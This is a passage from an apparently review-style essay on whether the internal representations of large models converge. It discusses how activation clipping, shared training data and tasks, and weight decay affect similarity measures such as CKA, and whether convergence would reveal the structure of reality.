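Even the trend that everyone reproduces may depend on how extreme activations are handled. Huh and colleagues clip them before comparing models, and later studies mostly kept this step. Shi and colleagues instead rescaled each activation vector to length 1, without clipping, for BLOOMZ at the middle layer. The correlation between similarity and model size went from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. This is one model family at one depth, but such a large reversal suggests that a few extreme activations strongly affect the trend, and other families need the same check.

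### Why models might agree

Large models' internal representations could become more alike because they all increasingly reflect the structure of the world, or because developers train the models on much the same data for much the same purposes. GPT, Llama and PaLM, for example, were all trained partly on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

Li and colleagues tested whether sharing data and tasks makes models' representations more similar by training pairs of small models, including image classifiers and language models. They varied data overlap by changing the fraction of training examples each pair shared, and task overlap by changing how many categories or kinds of text the pair shared. More overlap of either kind went with higher similarity, measured mainly with CKA, and the effect was strongest when both increased together.

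Sharing more categories also means sharing more examples, so Li and colleagues built a dataset that separates the two. Each image contains a coloured shape and a digit, and both models see the same images. At the lowest overlap, one model learns to name the shape and the other the digit. At an intermediate level, one might learn shape and digit while the other learns shape and colour. At the highest, both learn all three. But the number of categories also rises with the overlap, from about 10 to 800. Finer labels may constrain a network's geometry more, so they could make two networks more similar even if their tasks overlapped no more.

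Mehrer and colleagues found that training networks on separate sets of images changed their representations about as much as changing the random seed did. Two models may therefore develop similar representations without seeing the same examples, as long as their examples come from similar sources. This makes it hard to rule out similar training data as a cause of convergence in large models, because different collections of web pages still describe the same popular subjects in similar ways.

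Convergence can also depend on the training method. Shi and colleagues trained many linear networks to reconstruct their inputs. The output weights can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer, so the task does not determine the distances between representations in that layer. Without any penalty on the weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met their CKA criterion. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable once there was enough data. In this simple case, convergence depends on a detail of training rather than on how much the network has learned about the world.

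They also proved that, in an idealised model, two contrastive objectives can produce representations whose distances have the same order but different values. In ordinary image networks trained on 500,000 images, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives. Neither result directly shows what happens in large language models, but both are evidence against assuming that more data is enough to make models converge.

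*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain the alignment, because a response matrix also depends on the test inputs.

### Whether agreement would reveal reality

Landau and Keren distinguish two conclusions that someone might draw if a future test found complete convergence. The modest conclusion is that models converge on the statistics of whatever process generated their data, while the ambitious one is that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite the ambitious reading by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the philosophical view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is.

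Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores cannot support the ambitious conclusion, for the same reason that a second network could not settle the case of the dog and the dimly lit horse. They cite Gröger and colleagues' calibration as a practical example of the problem. Shi and colleagues' results weaken that example, but the argument does not depend on it.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This seems to be partly a matter of wording, because a table of PMI values determines a set of similarities that a network could reproduce. A more serious difficulty is the assumption behind the table that images and captions match one to one. "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and each of those photographs has many possible captions. Images and text therefore need not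 have the same PMI values, and two ideal learners could learn different similarities even if each described its own data perfectly.

Landau and Keren ask for evidence of how later parts of the system use a state. On the theories of meaning they favour, whether that use leads to success also counts. To provide this evidence, researchers would need to identify the states that matter for a particular task and trace their effects through the network, as the patching and steering experiments described earlier begin to do.
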